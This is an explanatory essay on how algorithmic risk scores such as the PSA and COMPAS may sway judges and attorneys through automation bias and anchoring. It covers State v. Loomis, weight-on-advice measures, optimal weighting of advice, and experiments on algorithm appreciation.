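# Automation Bias and Anchoring in Judges and Attorneys Who See Algorithmic Risk Scores

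## What do judges and attorneys see, and why might it sway them?

A risk score is a number or category, computed from recorded facts about a defendant, that estimates the chance of a future event such as a new arrest or a missed court date. Many courts in the United States show these scores to judges and attorneys when a judge is deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, and some also show them at sentencing. The judge makes the final decision, but critics worry that the score influences it more than it should. They cite psychological findings that people sometimes rely on a machine instead of checking for themselves (automation bias) and that their numerical judgments drift toward a number they have just seen (anchoring).

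Two American tools appear often in the research. The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, estimates what a defendant will do between arrest and the end of the case. COMPAS, a commercial product, rates the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, and courts have used it at several stages of a case.

### From arrest to the first hearing

A man arrested on a felony charge in Madison, Wisconsin, in 2018 would go to the Dane County jail. Someone charged with a misdemeanor could pay a scheduled bail amount and leave, but he would first have to see a court commissioner, a judicial officer who handles early hearings, ordinarily within 48 hours. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, sat in on these hearings and interviewed the people who ran them, so we know fairly exactly how a score reached the people who used it.

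On the morning of the hearing, county employees called assessors get a list of new arrestees from the jail. They search Wisconsin's court database, the FBI's national crime records and public records from other places, type what they find into a program, and print a report with the PSA scores and a recommendation. The commissioner, the assistant district attorney and the public defender each receive a copy. (The county was running a randomized trial, so only defendants with even case numbers had a printout. Suppose this man's number is even.)

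His hearing lasts three to seven minutes, on an afternoon when the court may hear 20 to 40 defendants. The commissioner rereads the charges and the police affidavit, looks over the printout, and hears from two attorneys who have usually had their copies for only a few minutes. He often asks them to frame their arguments around the printout, or to explain why they want something different. If nobody has mentioned the scores by the end, the assessor frequently does. The commissioner then chooses between a signature bond, which lets the man leave without paying, and a cash bond, which keeps him in jail until he pays.

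Jason Hanson, the commissioner who heard most of these cases, told the researchers that he first looked at the failure-to-appear score and the missed court dates behind it, then checked for another pending case, then looked at the new-arrest score. He paid little attention to the violence flag, which he found too coarse, and even less to the recommendation, which he suspected came out of a local debate about community standards. Yet he called the PSA the best tool he had. A decision-maker like him can be strongly influenced by the scores while nearly ignoring the recommendation. Researchers who count only overrides (decisions that depart from the recommendation) would miss that influence.

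When the prosecutor agreed to a signature bond, the commissioner ordinarily ordered one. A score that influences the prosecutor can therefore decide a case even if it doesn't influence the commissioner.

### How a record becomes a score, and a score a recommendation

The PSA uses nine recorded facts. *How the PSA Works*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), lists which facts are used for each of three outcomes. APPR is a national initiative that supports courts using the tool. Assessors do not need to interview the defendant, and they do not enter race or gender.

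| Recorded fact | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at current arrest | | Yes | Only if 20 or younger with a current violent offense |
| Current violent offense | | | Yes |
| Pending charge at time of arrest | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | Any prior conviction | Yes | Any prior conviction |
| Prior felony conviction | Any prior conviction | Yes | Any prior conviction |
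| Prior violent conviction | | Yes | Yes |
| Missed court date in past two years | Yes | Yes | |
| Missed court date before that | Yes | | |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | | Yes | |

Each fact earns points. The program converts the totals for missed court dates and new arrests into two scales from 1 (lowest risk) to 6, and the total for violent arrest into a flag that is either present or absent. The developers worked from about 750,000 past cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*. They appear to have estimated the weights by logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and rounded them to whole numbers, according to *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's 2026 review of artificial intelligence in judicial decisions. The sum is simple enough to do by hand, but APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids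 hand scoring because people make mistakes. The same rules require each report to list the results for all nine factors and to keep the three scores separate.

A judge can see which facts raised a PSA score, but this also creates a risk of counting the same fact more than once. A recent missed court date, for example, already raises both the failure-to-appear score and the new-arrest score. A judge who reads the scores, then looks at the missed date, then hears the prosecutor mention it may count that fact several times.

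The PSA produces scores, and each court's own rules attach a recommended action to them. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* advises local judges, prosecutors, defense attorneys and other officials to write those rules together, as a grid. In the typical grid used by Tuolumne County (2024), in California, a defendant who scores 4 on both scales gets Release Level 2 of 4, which means the statutory conditions, court date reminders, a monthly check for new charges and anything else the judge orders for that case. The county also prints success rates beside the scores, in this case 73 percent likely to appear and 68 percent likely to stay free of arrest. In the City of New Orleans grid, the same two scores put a defendant on the fourth of five risk levels, and a violence flag adds another level. Defendants with identical records and scores would therefore get quite different recommendations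 in the two courts.

Dane County's grid had four recommendations: a signature bond, cash bail of $500 or less, cash bail between $501 and $2,500, and cash bail above $2,500. The cash bail recommendations gave a dollar figure to the person who had to choose one.

APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA* now urges courts to abandon this older kind of framework. It favors a grid that judges consult only after they have decided to release someone, with no recommendations for detention or cash bail. APPR supports the tool but thinks the look of the page can sway a judge. It advises against orange or red cells because these colors can needlessly raise concerns among decision-makers.

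### COMPAS at sentencing

Suppose the man in Madison pleads guilty. The judge may order a presentence investigation, a report on the defendant's background, which in Wisconsin may include a COMPAS assessment. Corrections staff compile the assessment from the criminal file and an interview. Probation and parole officers first used such tools to help choose supervision and treatment, and judges began using them later.

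A COMPAS report looks different from a PSA report. Three bars, each running from 1 to 10, show the risk of pretrial reoffending, general reoffending and violent reoffending, and a separate section covers needs such as housing or drug treatment. The R Street Institute (2023) lists the input categories as criminal history, substance use, family, employment and education, and living situation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that outside attempts to reconstruct the formula suggest it is a simple additive one, so COMPAS probably works more like the PSA than its reputation suggests. But unlike with the PSA, nobody in the courtroom can recalculate the score, because the developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), keeps the weights secret.

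Some places have used COMPAS much earlier in a case. In Broward County, Florida, defendants received scores when they were booked into jail, and judges used them in setting bond. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) described a 41-year-old man with armed robbery convictions who scored 3 and an 18-year-old woman with juvenile misdemeanors who scored 8. Over the next two years, the man committed a grand theft and the woman was not charged with any new crimes. Two cases are weak evidence about a tool's accuracy, and larger samples exist.

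### How well the tools predict

Researchers usually report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who went on to reoffend (or miss court) than to a randomly chosen person who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize two systematic reviews. One covered six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, and found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. The other covered nine tools used in sentencing and found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people, and from 0.42 to 0.82 when it included smaller studies. In the pretrial studies, the tools correctly ranked 64 to 73 of every 100 pairs of people with different outcomes, which makes the scores useful but far from certain.

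AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people, so a tool can rank them well even if its percentages are too high or too low. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few validation studies check the percentages. Tuolumne County took its printed success rates from the places where researchers developed and tested the PSA, pending local data. Someone could also easily misread the scale. The worst failure-to-appear score, 6 out of 6, looks like near-certain failure, but by the county's printed rates, 65 percent of people with that score are likely to come to court.

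Angwin and colleagues followed more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County who had received COMPAS scores. Of those the tool marked as likely to reoffend, 61 percent were arrested again within two years, while 20 percent of those it predicted would commit a violent crime were arrested for one. The tool wrongly marked Black defendants as future offenders at almost twice the rate for white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis.

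### State v. Loomis

The leading American case on judges and risk scores is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, decided in 2016 (FindLaw reproduces the opinions). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The bar chart in his COMPAS report showed high risk on all three measures.

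The presentence report included a warning that risk scores are not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor still cited the scores as factors in the appropriate sentence. The judge then listed the risk assessment among his reasons for ruling out probation, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, even though that use of the score fits poorly with the warning.

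Loomis argued that this violated due process because he could not test the accuracy of a secret formula, he was entitled to an individual sentence rather than one based on group data, and the tool took gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that Loomis could at least check the 21 questions and answers printed in his COMPAS report, and could argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong.

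The court did limit how judges may use COMPAS. A judge may consider it when diverting a low-risk offender from prison, assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, or setting the terms of probation. A judge may not use it to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor on community supervision. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. The permitted and prohibited uses are hard to keep separate, since a finding that someone cannot live safely in the community usually leads to prison.

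Every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must now list those limits. The court also wanted it to give judges five cautions:

- The developer has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.
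- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, no one had yet validated it on a Wisconsin population, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating.
- The developer built COMPAS for corrections decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The majority said it required the cautions partly to stop judges from giving the scores "undue weight". A concurring justice went further, saying that a judge may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Another complained that the court itself understood the tool poorly and had received few answers when it asked both sides how the tool worked.

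All five cautions concern the tool, not the possibility that a reader might shift toward a number without noticing. The court had little evidence about whether this had happened, and accepted the trial judge's later statement that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. He may have been right, but people cannot reliably report influences they do not notice, so researchers have since tested warnings like these in experiments.

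### Four ways a score could go wrong in a reader's hands

Automation bias is over-reliance on automated advice. Much of the early research took place in aircraft cockpits, with later work in health care. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides the errors into two classes. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice despite contrary evidence. For example, a judge might demand cash bail because of a high failure-to-appear score, even though the public defender has just shown that the missed court dates belong to someone else. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a judge sees no violence flag and skips over the threats in the police affidavit.

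Anchoring is the tendency to shift a numerical judgment toward a number seen beforehand, even an uninformative one. The concept comes from the psychology of judgment and isn't specific to machines. For example, a prosecutor who would have asked for $300 in bail might ask for $1,000 after reading a recommendation of $501 to $2,500.

Automation bias and anchoring are easy to confuse because both would move a judge toward the score, but they call for different remedies. Carefully checking the record should protect a judge from automation bias but may do much less against anchoring, because the score can shift the point from which the judge starts checking.

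In psychological research on how people take advice, algorithm appreciation means giving advice more weight when it is labeled as coming from an algorithm than when the same advice is labeled as coming from a person. For example, a commissioner might disregard a pretrial officer's judgment that a defendant is high risk, but order cash bail when an algorithm's printout shows the same rating. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to give advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm, often after seeing the algorithm err. Researchers have mostly studied it in forecasting. In court, a judge might release a defendant with a low score, read a week later that he has been arrested, and stop looking at the scores.

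De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that automation bias appears mainly in diagnostic tasks, where a true answer exists and a person could in principle find it, while aversion to algorithms appears mainly in predictions of human behavior, where every forecaster is sometimes wrong. Bail decisions depend on such predictions, so findings from cockpits may not apply to them. However, complex tasks and time pressure appear to increase over-reliance, and a Dane County hearing took three to seven minutes. Accountability appears to reduce over-reliance, and judges decide in public. Because these conditions point in different directions, only evidence on how people respond to risk scores can show which tendency is stronger in court.

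### Three comparisons to keep apart

That evidence comes from studies with different designs. Some experimenters give two groups the same number as advice, but tell one group that it came from an algorithm and the other that it came from people. Any difference between the groups shows the effect of the label, but not how much the number sways people under either label. Researchers often measure that with the weight on advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two.

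Other studies compare legal professionals with lay people. Most experiments recruit members of the public, who have never set bail and will never be held responsible for a bad release decision. Judges and attorneys have habits, training and reputations that could strengthen or weaken a score's influence, so one can only guess whether a result from one group applies to the other.

Laboratory experiments can isolate a score's effect by showing the same case with and without it, but the decisions don't send anyone to jail. The effect is harder to isolate in real court decisions because much else happens at once. Even a randomized field trial has trouble keeping knowledge of the scores out of its control group. Hanson told Greiner and colleagues that as he grew familiar with the PSA, he got better at guessing the scores of defendants whose printouts he never saw.

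## When is following a risk score a mistake?

Suppose a court commissioner thinks a defendant has a 40 percent chance of missing court. He then reads a score that puts the chance at 70 percent, and he settles on 52 percent. The score influenced him, but that isn't necessarily a mistake. A score that predicts better than chance carries information, so a rational reader should move toward it. Whether he moved too far or not far enough depends on how accurate the score is compared with his own judgment.

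*Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025) criticizes an experiment in which Rastogi and colleagues asked online workers to predict whether students would pass a class. The researchers told the workers that an AI model was 85 percent accurate and gave them practice questions that seemed to confirm it, but the model was about 60 percent accurate on the main task. When the model was wrong, workers who saw its predictions did worse than workers who had no help, and the researchers attributed this to anchoring bias. Collins replies that people who believe a model is 85 percent accurate have good reason to follow it. Workers who saw the predictions also did much better than the unaided group when the model was right.

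The workers reasoned sensibly from a false claim. If a vendor exaggerated a risk score's accuracy, judges would make bad decisions for the same reason. Telling them the true accuracy would help more than training them to resist anchors.

### Measuring how far people move

Psychologists usually measure the influence of advice with the judge-advisor design. A participant makes an estimate, sees another estimate as advice, and then gives a final estimate. The "judge" is the participant, who is rarely a judge in the legal sense. Researchers have used the design for tasks as different as counting people in a photograph and predicting crime.

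In *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025), participants read a short profile of a real Florida defendant and estimated the chance that he or she would commit another felony within two years. They then saw an estimate from an algorithm, an experienced judge or a survey of people like themselves. Their first forecast was shown on the screen, and they could change it or enter the same number again.

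Researchers then calculate each person's weight on advice:

weight on advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The commissioner moved from 40 to 52, which is 12 of the 30 points between his starting point and the score. His weight on advice is 12 ÷ 30, or 0.4. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it outright.

A weight of 0.4 is fairly typical. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, participants moved their estimates 32 percent of the way toward the advice when the description of the advisor suggested low quality, 37 percent when it was neutral and 48 percent when it suggested high quality.

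The formula is unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the first estimate is 69 and the advice is 70, a small revision produces a huge ratio, and if the two numbers are equal, the ratio is undefined. For one of its summaries, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) therefore drops cases where the advice is within five units of the first estimate, then sets ratios below 0 to 0 and ratios above 1 to 1. This makes the average more stable, but a person who moves away from a score then looks the same as a person who ignores it. Kennedy and colleagues use absolute distances instead, so by their formula a commissioner who went from 40 down to 28 would also get a weight of 0.4.

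The average weight people give to a score can also be misleading. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) cites four earlier experiments in which people chose either their own estimate or the adviser's in close to half of cases, rather than combining the two. An average weight of 0.4 could mean that everyone moves partway toward the score, or that six people in ten ignore it and four copy it, which would be very different problems in a courthouse.

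### How much weight does a score deserve?

Bednarik and Schultze also work out which weight would make the revised estimate most accurate. They assume that neither the person's estimates nor the advisor's are systematically too high or too low, and that their errors are independent, so the advisor is no more or less likely to guess too high on a case when the person does.

Let P be the variance of the person's errors (the average squared error) and S the variance of the score's errors. If the person gives the score a weight of w, the revised estimate is (1 − w) times the first estimate plus w times the score. Because the errors are independent, the variance of its error is

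(1 − w)² × P + w² × S

A small w keeps most of the person's error, and a large w brings in most of the score's. To find the minimum, set the derivative to zero, which gives −2(1 − w)P + 2wS = 0. Rearranging,

best w = P ÷ (P + S)

The best weight to give advice is the variance of the person's own errors divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the advice's errors. Two equally accurate sources should get equal weight, and the score should get more weight as the person's own estimates get worse.

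Suppose the commissioner's errors have a standard deviation of 20 points and the score's errors have one of 10. The variances are 400 and 100, so the best weight to give the score is 400 ÷ 500, or 0.8, and he should have moved to 64 percent.

| Weight on the score | Revised estimate | Standard deviation of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores it) | 40% | 20.0 points |
| 0.4 (the commissioner) | 52% | 12.6 points |
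| 0.5 (averages) | 55% | 11.2 points |
| 0.8 (best) | 64% | 8.9 points |
| 1 (copies it) | 70% | 10.0 points |

With these invented figures, the commissioner relied on the score too little and would have done better to copy it. He would have done better still to give his own rough estimate some weight, because it adds information. If we swap the two figures so that he is the more accurate source, the best weight for the score falls to 0.2, and the same move to 52 percent relies on it too much.

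People also have to know how accurate they are, and judges get poor feedback. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, nobody can observe whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have committed a crime if released. Bednarik and Schultze model what happens when people misjudge their relative accuracy. If the commissioner thinks his accuracy relative to the score is three times what it really is (measured in variances), he gives the score a weight of 0.57. The standard deviation of his error is then 10.3 points, slightly larger than if he had copied the score.

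The assumption of independent errors is doubtful in court, because the judge and the tool read much of the same record. If a database wrongly lists a missed court date, both will probably overestimate the risk. *A Bayesian Framework for Combining Valuation Estimates* (2007) credits Bates and Granger, who studied forecasting in the 1960s, with the method for this situation. If C is the covariance of the two sets of errors (how much they rise and fall together),

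best w = (P − C) ÷ (P + S − 2C)

With the same standard deviations of 20 and 10, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors raises the best weight on the score from 0.8 to about 0.89. At a correlation of 0.5 the best weight is 1, so the commissioner's own estimate no longer adds anything. Correlated errors shift the best weight toward the more accurate source. If the standard deviations were reversed, making the commissioner the better forecaster, a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the best weight on the score to zero.

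All of this assumes that an overestimate is as bad as an underestimate of the same size. A judge may reasonably think that jailing someone who would have come to court is worse than releasing someone who doesn't, or the reverse. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports that the best weights for combining forecasts depend strongly on this kind of asymmetry.

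Nobody can calculate exactly how much weight a commissioner should give a risk score in a particular case. The commissioner doesn't record his own estimate before seeing the score, and whether the defendant comes to court doesn't reveal how likely that was. Researchers therefore look for signs of bias they can detect without knowing the right weight.

### What would show bias?

A number that contains no information deserves no weight, so any movement toward it is a mistake. In four experiments, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017, *On the inability to ignore useless advice*) gave participants advice that was introduced as useless. The participants moved toward it anyway, and deliberate use of the advice did not fully explain the movement. The advice came from a random number generator, according to *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter on such experiments.

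Schultze and colleagues also found that this anchoring didn't depend on the quality of the advice, so some of the movement toward a good score may also be anchoring. The commissioner could anchor on the score and still rely on it too little, if he deliberately gives it almost no weight and anchoring makes up only part of the shortfall.

Showing judges random scores for real defendants would be unethical, but Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in college admissions, reported in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*. They built two models of about equal accuracy, which put 73 percent of 19,545 applicants in different score bands, and randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. When the models disagreed, applicants whose more favorable score was shown were admitted at a rate 0.42 percentage points higher, a difference not statistically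 distinguishable from zero. The margin of error allows for an effect of about 1 point, which would still matter to these applicants because only around 4 percent of them got in.

However, a large effect wouldn't have proved that the officers were biased, because someone who sees only one of two informative scores should respond to that score. An experiment like this shows whether an arbitrary choice of model changes people's lives, which could be unfair even if everyone who saw the scores responded rationally.

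Wrong scores make a better test of automation bias, if the reader has some way to notice the error. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. A computer glitch fed false zeros into the county's risk tool, which scores cases from 1 to 20, so workers saw some wrong scores. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers opened an investigation in almost 60 percent of cases where the correct score was higher, and in around 30 percent of the others. They could still hear the caller and look up the underlying records, and they evidently caught many of the errors.

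De-Arteaga and colleagues also mention research on judges in Maryland, where people had miscalculated some sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offenses. This suggests that readers may check a number more carefully when they dislike the outcome it supports.

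Studies that count only the errors caused by wrong advice leave out the benefits of right advice. Collins notes that in the student experiment, whatever made workers less likely to follow the model's wrong advice also made them less likely to follow its right advice, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

Readers might also neglect facts that the score leaves out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give a defendant's remorse or gang tattoo as examples of things a judge can see but a tool can't detect. To test for this, an experimenter could vary both whether the police affidavit mentions threats and whether the reader sees a score. If the threats raise estimates by 15 points without a score but only 5 points with one, the score has probably led readers to neglect evidence it doesn't include. The same drop in the effect of a missed court date would be sensible, because the score already includes missed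 court dates.

A person can follow a tool about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate errors in how often people follow a tool from errors in when they follow it. They do this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who follows the tool equally often but always in the best cases. They reanalyzed an experiment in which people answered law school admission test questions with help from an AI model. The participants followed the model more often than they should have, but this hurt their performance only a little. Failing to tell when the model was likely to be right hurt it much more.

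A rational reader should reach the same answer from the same facts and score, whichever comes first. Fogliato and colleagues asked online participants to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the score from the start, and others made their own prediction first and then revised it. The two groups did not clearly differ in accuracy. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that people who predicted first came closer to the right level of reliance on the score, though they were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

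One reason order might matter is that an estimate formed after seeing a score is no longer an independent second opinion. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023) shows this with a mathematical model in which an algorithm ranks options and shortlists some, and a person chooses from the shortlist. If the person treats the algorithm's ranking as the truth, the two together are always less accurate than the algorithm alone.

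The order in which people see information also affects how well laboratory results apply to court. In the judge-advisor design, people commit to an estimate before they see the advice, and *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that people heavily discount advice that is far from their own opinion. The Dane County commissioner looked at the printout before he had heard from either attorney. He had less of an opinion to defend, so laboratory results may understate how much a score influences someone like him.

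### Why agreement is not influence

Court statistics often show how many decisions match a risk tool's recommendation, but a judge who agrees with it might have made the same decision anyway. Guo and colleagues therefore define reliance as the probability of choosing the tool's answer when it differs from the person's own.

In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, a judge would have chosen the recommended action anyway in 70. In the other 30, the recommendation changes the judge's mind 9 times. The court would report 79 percent agreement, although the judge's reliance is 30 percent (9 of 30).

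A judge and a risk score will sometimes agree by chance. Suppose a judge orders release without payment in 80 percent of cases and the court's grid independently recommends it in 80 percent. Both will favor it in 64 percent of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and both will oppose it in another 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2), so they'll agree in 68 percent. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) uses the same arithmetic for two independent voters, each with some chance of being right. In practice, the judge's decision and the grid's recommendation both depend on the defendant's record, so they would match more often even if the judge never saw the recommendation. The 70 percent agreement rate that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report from the Wisconsin trial therefore doesn't show how many decisions the recommendations changed.

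Judges can also agree with a risk score more often without being more influenced by it. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) points out that when two people decide independently, how often they agree depends on how accurate each of them is. If a county replaced its tool with a more accurate one, its judges would probably agree with the new tool more often, even if they never looked at its scores.

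An override can also hide a recommendation's influence. A commissioner who would have set bail at $5,000 might see a recommendation of $500 or less and set it at $2,000. The court would record an override, but the recommendation may have led the commissioner to cut bail by more than half.

To measure a score's influence, researchers need to know what people would have decided without it. They can ask for a decision before showing the score, as in the judge-advisor design, or show the score in a random half of cases and compare the two halves. The random comparison can reveal a change in the overall pattern of decisions, but not which defendants the score affected. If the score led a judge to detain ten people who would otherwise have gone home and to release ten others, the detention rate would stay the same.

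### Estimates, sentences and defaults

The weight on advice only makes sense when the score and the judgment are on the same scale, for example when a person estimates the percentage chance of rearrest and then sees a score that is also a percentage. A change in that estimate is the simplest way for a score to influence someone, and most laboratory studies of risk scores measure it. But judges usually set bail, order conditions or impose a sentence rather than announce a percentage.

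Suppose a judge plans a sentence of 24 months, reads a COMPAS score of 7 out of 10 and imposes 30 months. You can't calculate a weight on advice from this, because the sentence and the score are on different scales and you can't measure the distance between them. The score may have lengthened the sentence by raising the judge's estimate of the risk. It may also have acted as a plain anchor, although anchoring tends to be weaker across different scales.

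The score may also have made the judge care more about risk. Lee and colleagues cite laboratory work by Green and Chen, who found that risk assessments can change how people weigh risk against other considerations. In that case, the judge's estimate of risk could be accurate and the sentence could still be distorted, because sentencing must also consider retribution and deterrence.

Law and values, not a statistical formula, determine how many months an extra 10 points of risk should add to a sentence. In Wisconsin, *Loomis* forbids judges to use COMPAS to decide how severe a sentence should be. A judge there who adds six months because of the score makes a legal mistake, even if the score is right.

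A recommendation can also influence a judge by acting as a default. A judge who has no opinion about the defendant's risk, or who disagrees with the score, may still follow the recommendation because departing from it takes effort, requires an explanation or invites blame if something goes wrong. Allegheny County made its default explicit. If the tool gave a high enough score for the risk that a child would have to leave home, it flagged the case, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Workers still overrode this default in many cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that they investigated 66 percent of the flagged cases, and 57 percent of the cases flagged only because of the glitch.

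Default recommendations may also affect some defendants more than others. Kentucky introduced bail recommendations tied to risk scores. Albright, as summarized by Lee and colleagues, found that judges were more likely to override these recommendations with harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

Researchers could separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a score by comparing defendants whose scores are nearly equal but fall on opposite sides of a cutoff in the court's grid. If judges treat these defendants very differently, the recommendation is probably the cause. Officials could then reduce its influence by redrawing the grid or making it easier for judges to depart from it, while a more accurate score might make little difference.

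## Do people rely on algorithms more than on other people as tasks get harder?

People do rely more on algorithms in at least one kind of task, estimating the size of crowds in photographs. They give more weight to advice labeled as an algorithm's than to the same advice labeled as other people's, and the gap grows slightly when the photograph is hard to judge. Predicting what a defendant will do is also hard. If difficulty makes people rely more on algorithms in particular, a risk score will influence judges most when they are least sure of their own judgment.

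### Aversion and appreciation

Psychologists long assumed that people distrust algorithms. In the 1950s Paul Meehl reported that simple formulas predicted better than clinical psychologists, and many of the psychologists refused to believe him. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published experiments that supported the assumption. Participants chose between an algorithm's forecasts and either their own or another participant's. Those who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than the people. They were more forgiving of human mistakes.

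Later writers often cited this as evidence of a general aversion to algorithms. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out that participants who had seen no mistakes either preferred the algorithm or had no preference. In their own experiments, Logg and colleagues gave everyone the same advice under different labels. The advice in the first three tasks below was an average of earlier participants' guesses. Averaging is a simple algorithm, so both labels were true.

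| Task | Weight on "algorithm" | Weight on "people" |
|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight from a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecast songs' positions on next week's chart | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict how much someone would like a possible date | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guess the man's weight, with one other participant as the human adviser | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The preference for algorithms held even in a dating task, where participants gave human advice about 0.11 less weight than algorithmic advice. The 119 researchers whom Logg and colleagues asked to predict the result had expected human advice to get 0.14 more weight.

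The preference for algorithms weakened when people could choose their own judgment instead. In another experiment, participants picked whose estimate would determine their bonus. The algorithm was picked by 88 percent of those choosing between it and another participant, but by only 66 percent of those choosing between it and themselves. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore probably confidence in one's own opinion. To test whether people treat algorithms differently from other advisers, researchers need to compare an algorithm with a human adviser, as most of the experiments on difficulty described below do.

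### Counting crowds

*Essays on the Human Propensity to Rely on Algorithms* (Bogert, 2021) describes three experiments that Bogert ran with Aaron Schecter and Richard Watson. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, and analyzed data from 1,500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

Each participant saw ten photographs of crowds of between 15 and 5,000 people. For each one, they guessed the number of people, rated their confidence, saw advice and guessed again. Five of the photographs were hard. The other five were easier because each showed only one corner of a hard photograph, enlarged to the same size. Participants earned $1.50, and the most accurate fifth received a bonus.

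The researchers falsely attributed the advice to either "an algorithm trained on 5,000 images" or the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first two experiments, the advice was always the correct answer, taken from the database that supplied the pictures. The researchers chose a large crowd as the human adviser because the average of many guesses is often accurate and because people give more weight to many advisers than to one. The experiments therefore compare an algorithm with a fairly strong form of social influence, the effect of other people's judgments on one's own.

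In experiment 1, each of the 530 participants saw only one of the labels. In experiment 2, each of the 514 participants saw both labels, each on five pictures. The table gives the weight on advice for someone whose first guesses were of average accuracy, calculated from Bogert's regression results.

| | Easy picture | Hard picture |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, crowd label | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Experiment 1, algorithm label | 0.46 | 0.63 |
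| Experiment 2, crowd label | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Experiment 2, algorithm label | 0.48 | 0.64 |

People relied on both advisers more when the picture was hard. Gino and Moore had already found this for advice from other people. In experiment 1, difficulty raised the weight on the crowd's advice by 0.132 and the weight on the algorithm's by 0.169. The 0.037 difference is the evidence that difficulty increases reliance on algorithms more than on people, and it is only about a quarter of the increase for the crowd.

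Suppose a picture contains 1,000 people and someone first guesses 600. If the picture is hard rather than easy, this person shifts the guess 53 people further toward advice labeled as coming from a crowd, or 68 people further toward advice labeled as coming from an algorithm. The extra effect of difficulty for the algorithm is therefore 15 people. The label has a larger effect than this even on easy pictures, where people shift their guess about 38 people further when the advice is labeled as an algorithm's rather than a crowd's.

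Bogert also adjusted for confidence and question order. The extra reliance on the algorithm hardly changed (0.036), but the effect of difficulty on reliance on the crowd fell to 0.081, which makes the extra reliance look larger by comparison. However, low confidence is probably one reason people take advice on hard pictures, so adjusting for it removes part of the effect of difficulty.

In experiment 2, people seem to have preferred the algorithm on easy pictures too, though by less than on hard ones. The extra reliance on the algorithm for hard pictures was 0.038. Bogert concludes that the preference came entirely from the hard pictures, because the label's effect on easy ones was a statistically insignificant 0.027. But his model also lets the label's effect vary with accuracy, so 0.027 applies to the people with the worst first guesses. For someone of average accuracy, the model implies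 an effect of about 0.05 on easy pictures.

### When the advice was wrong

The advice in the first two experiments was always right, so participants would have done best to copy it. On average, they moved their answers only about halfway toward it, so they relied too little on both advisers. These experiments show a preference for algorithms but cannot show over-reliance on them.

In experiment 3, the 456 participants received correct advice on half of the pictures and advice that doubled the true number of people on the other half. Each participant again saw only one label. The extra reliance on the algorithm for hard pictures was 0.037, almost the same as before.

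On easy pictures, people partly noticed the bad advice. They gave the crowd's advice 0.11 less weight when it was wrong and the algorithm's 0.15 less. The extra penalty for the algorithm was small (0.035) and only just statistically significant (p = 0.043), and it didn't cancel the algorithm's advantage. Even when the advice was double the true number, people with average accuracy gave it about 0.09 more weight if it was labeled as the algorithm's.

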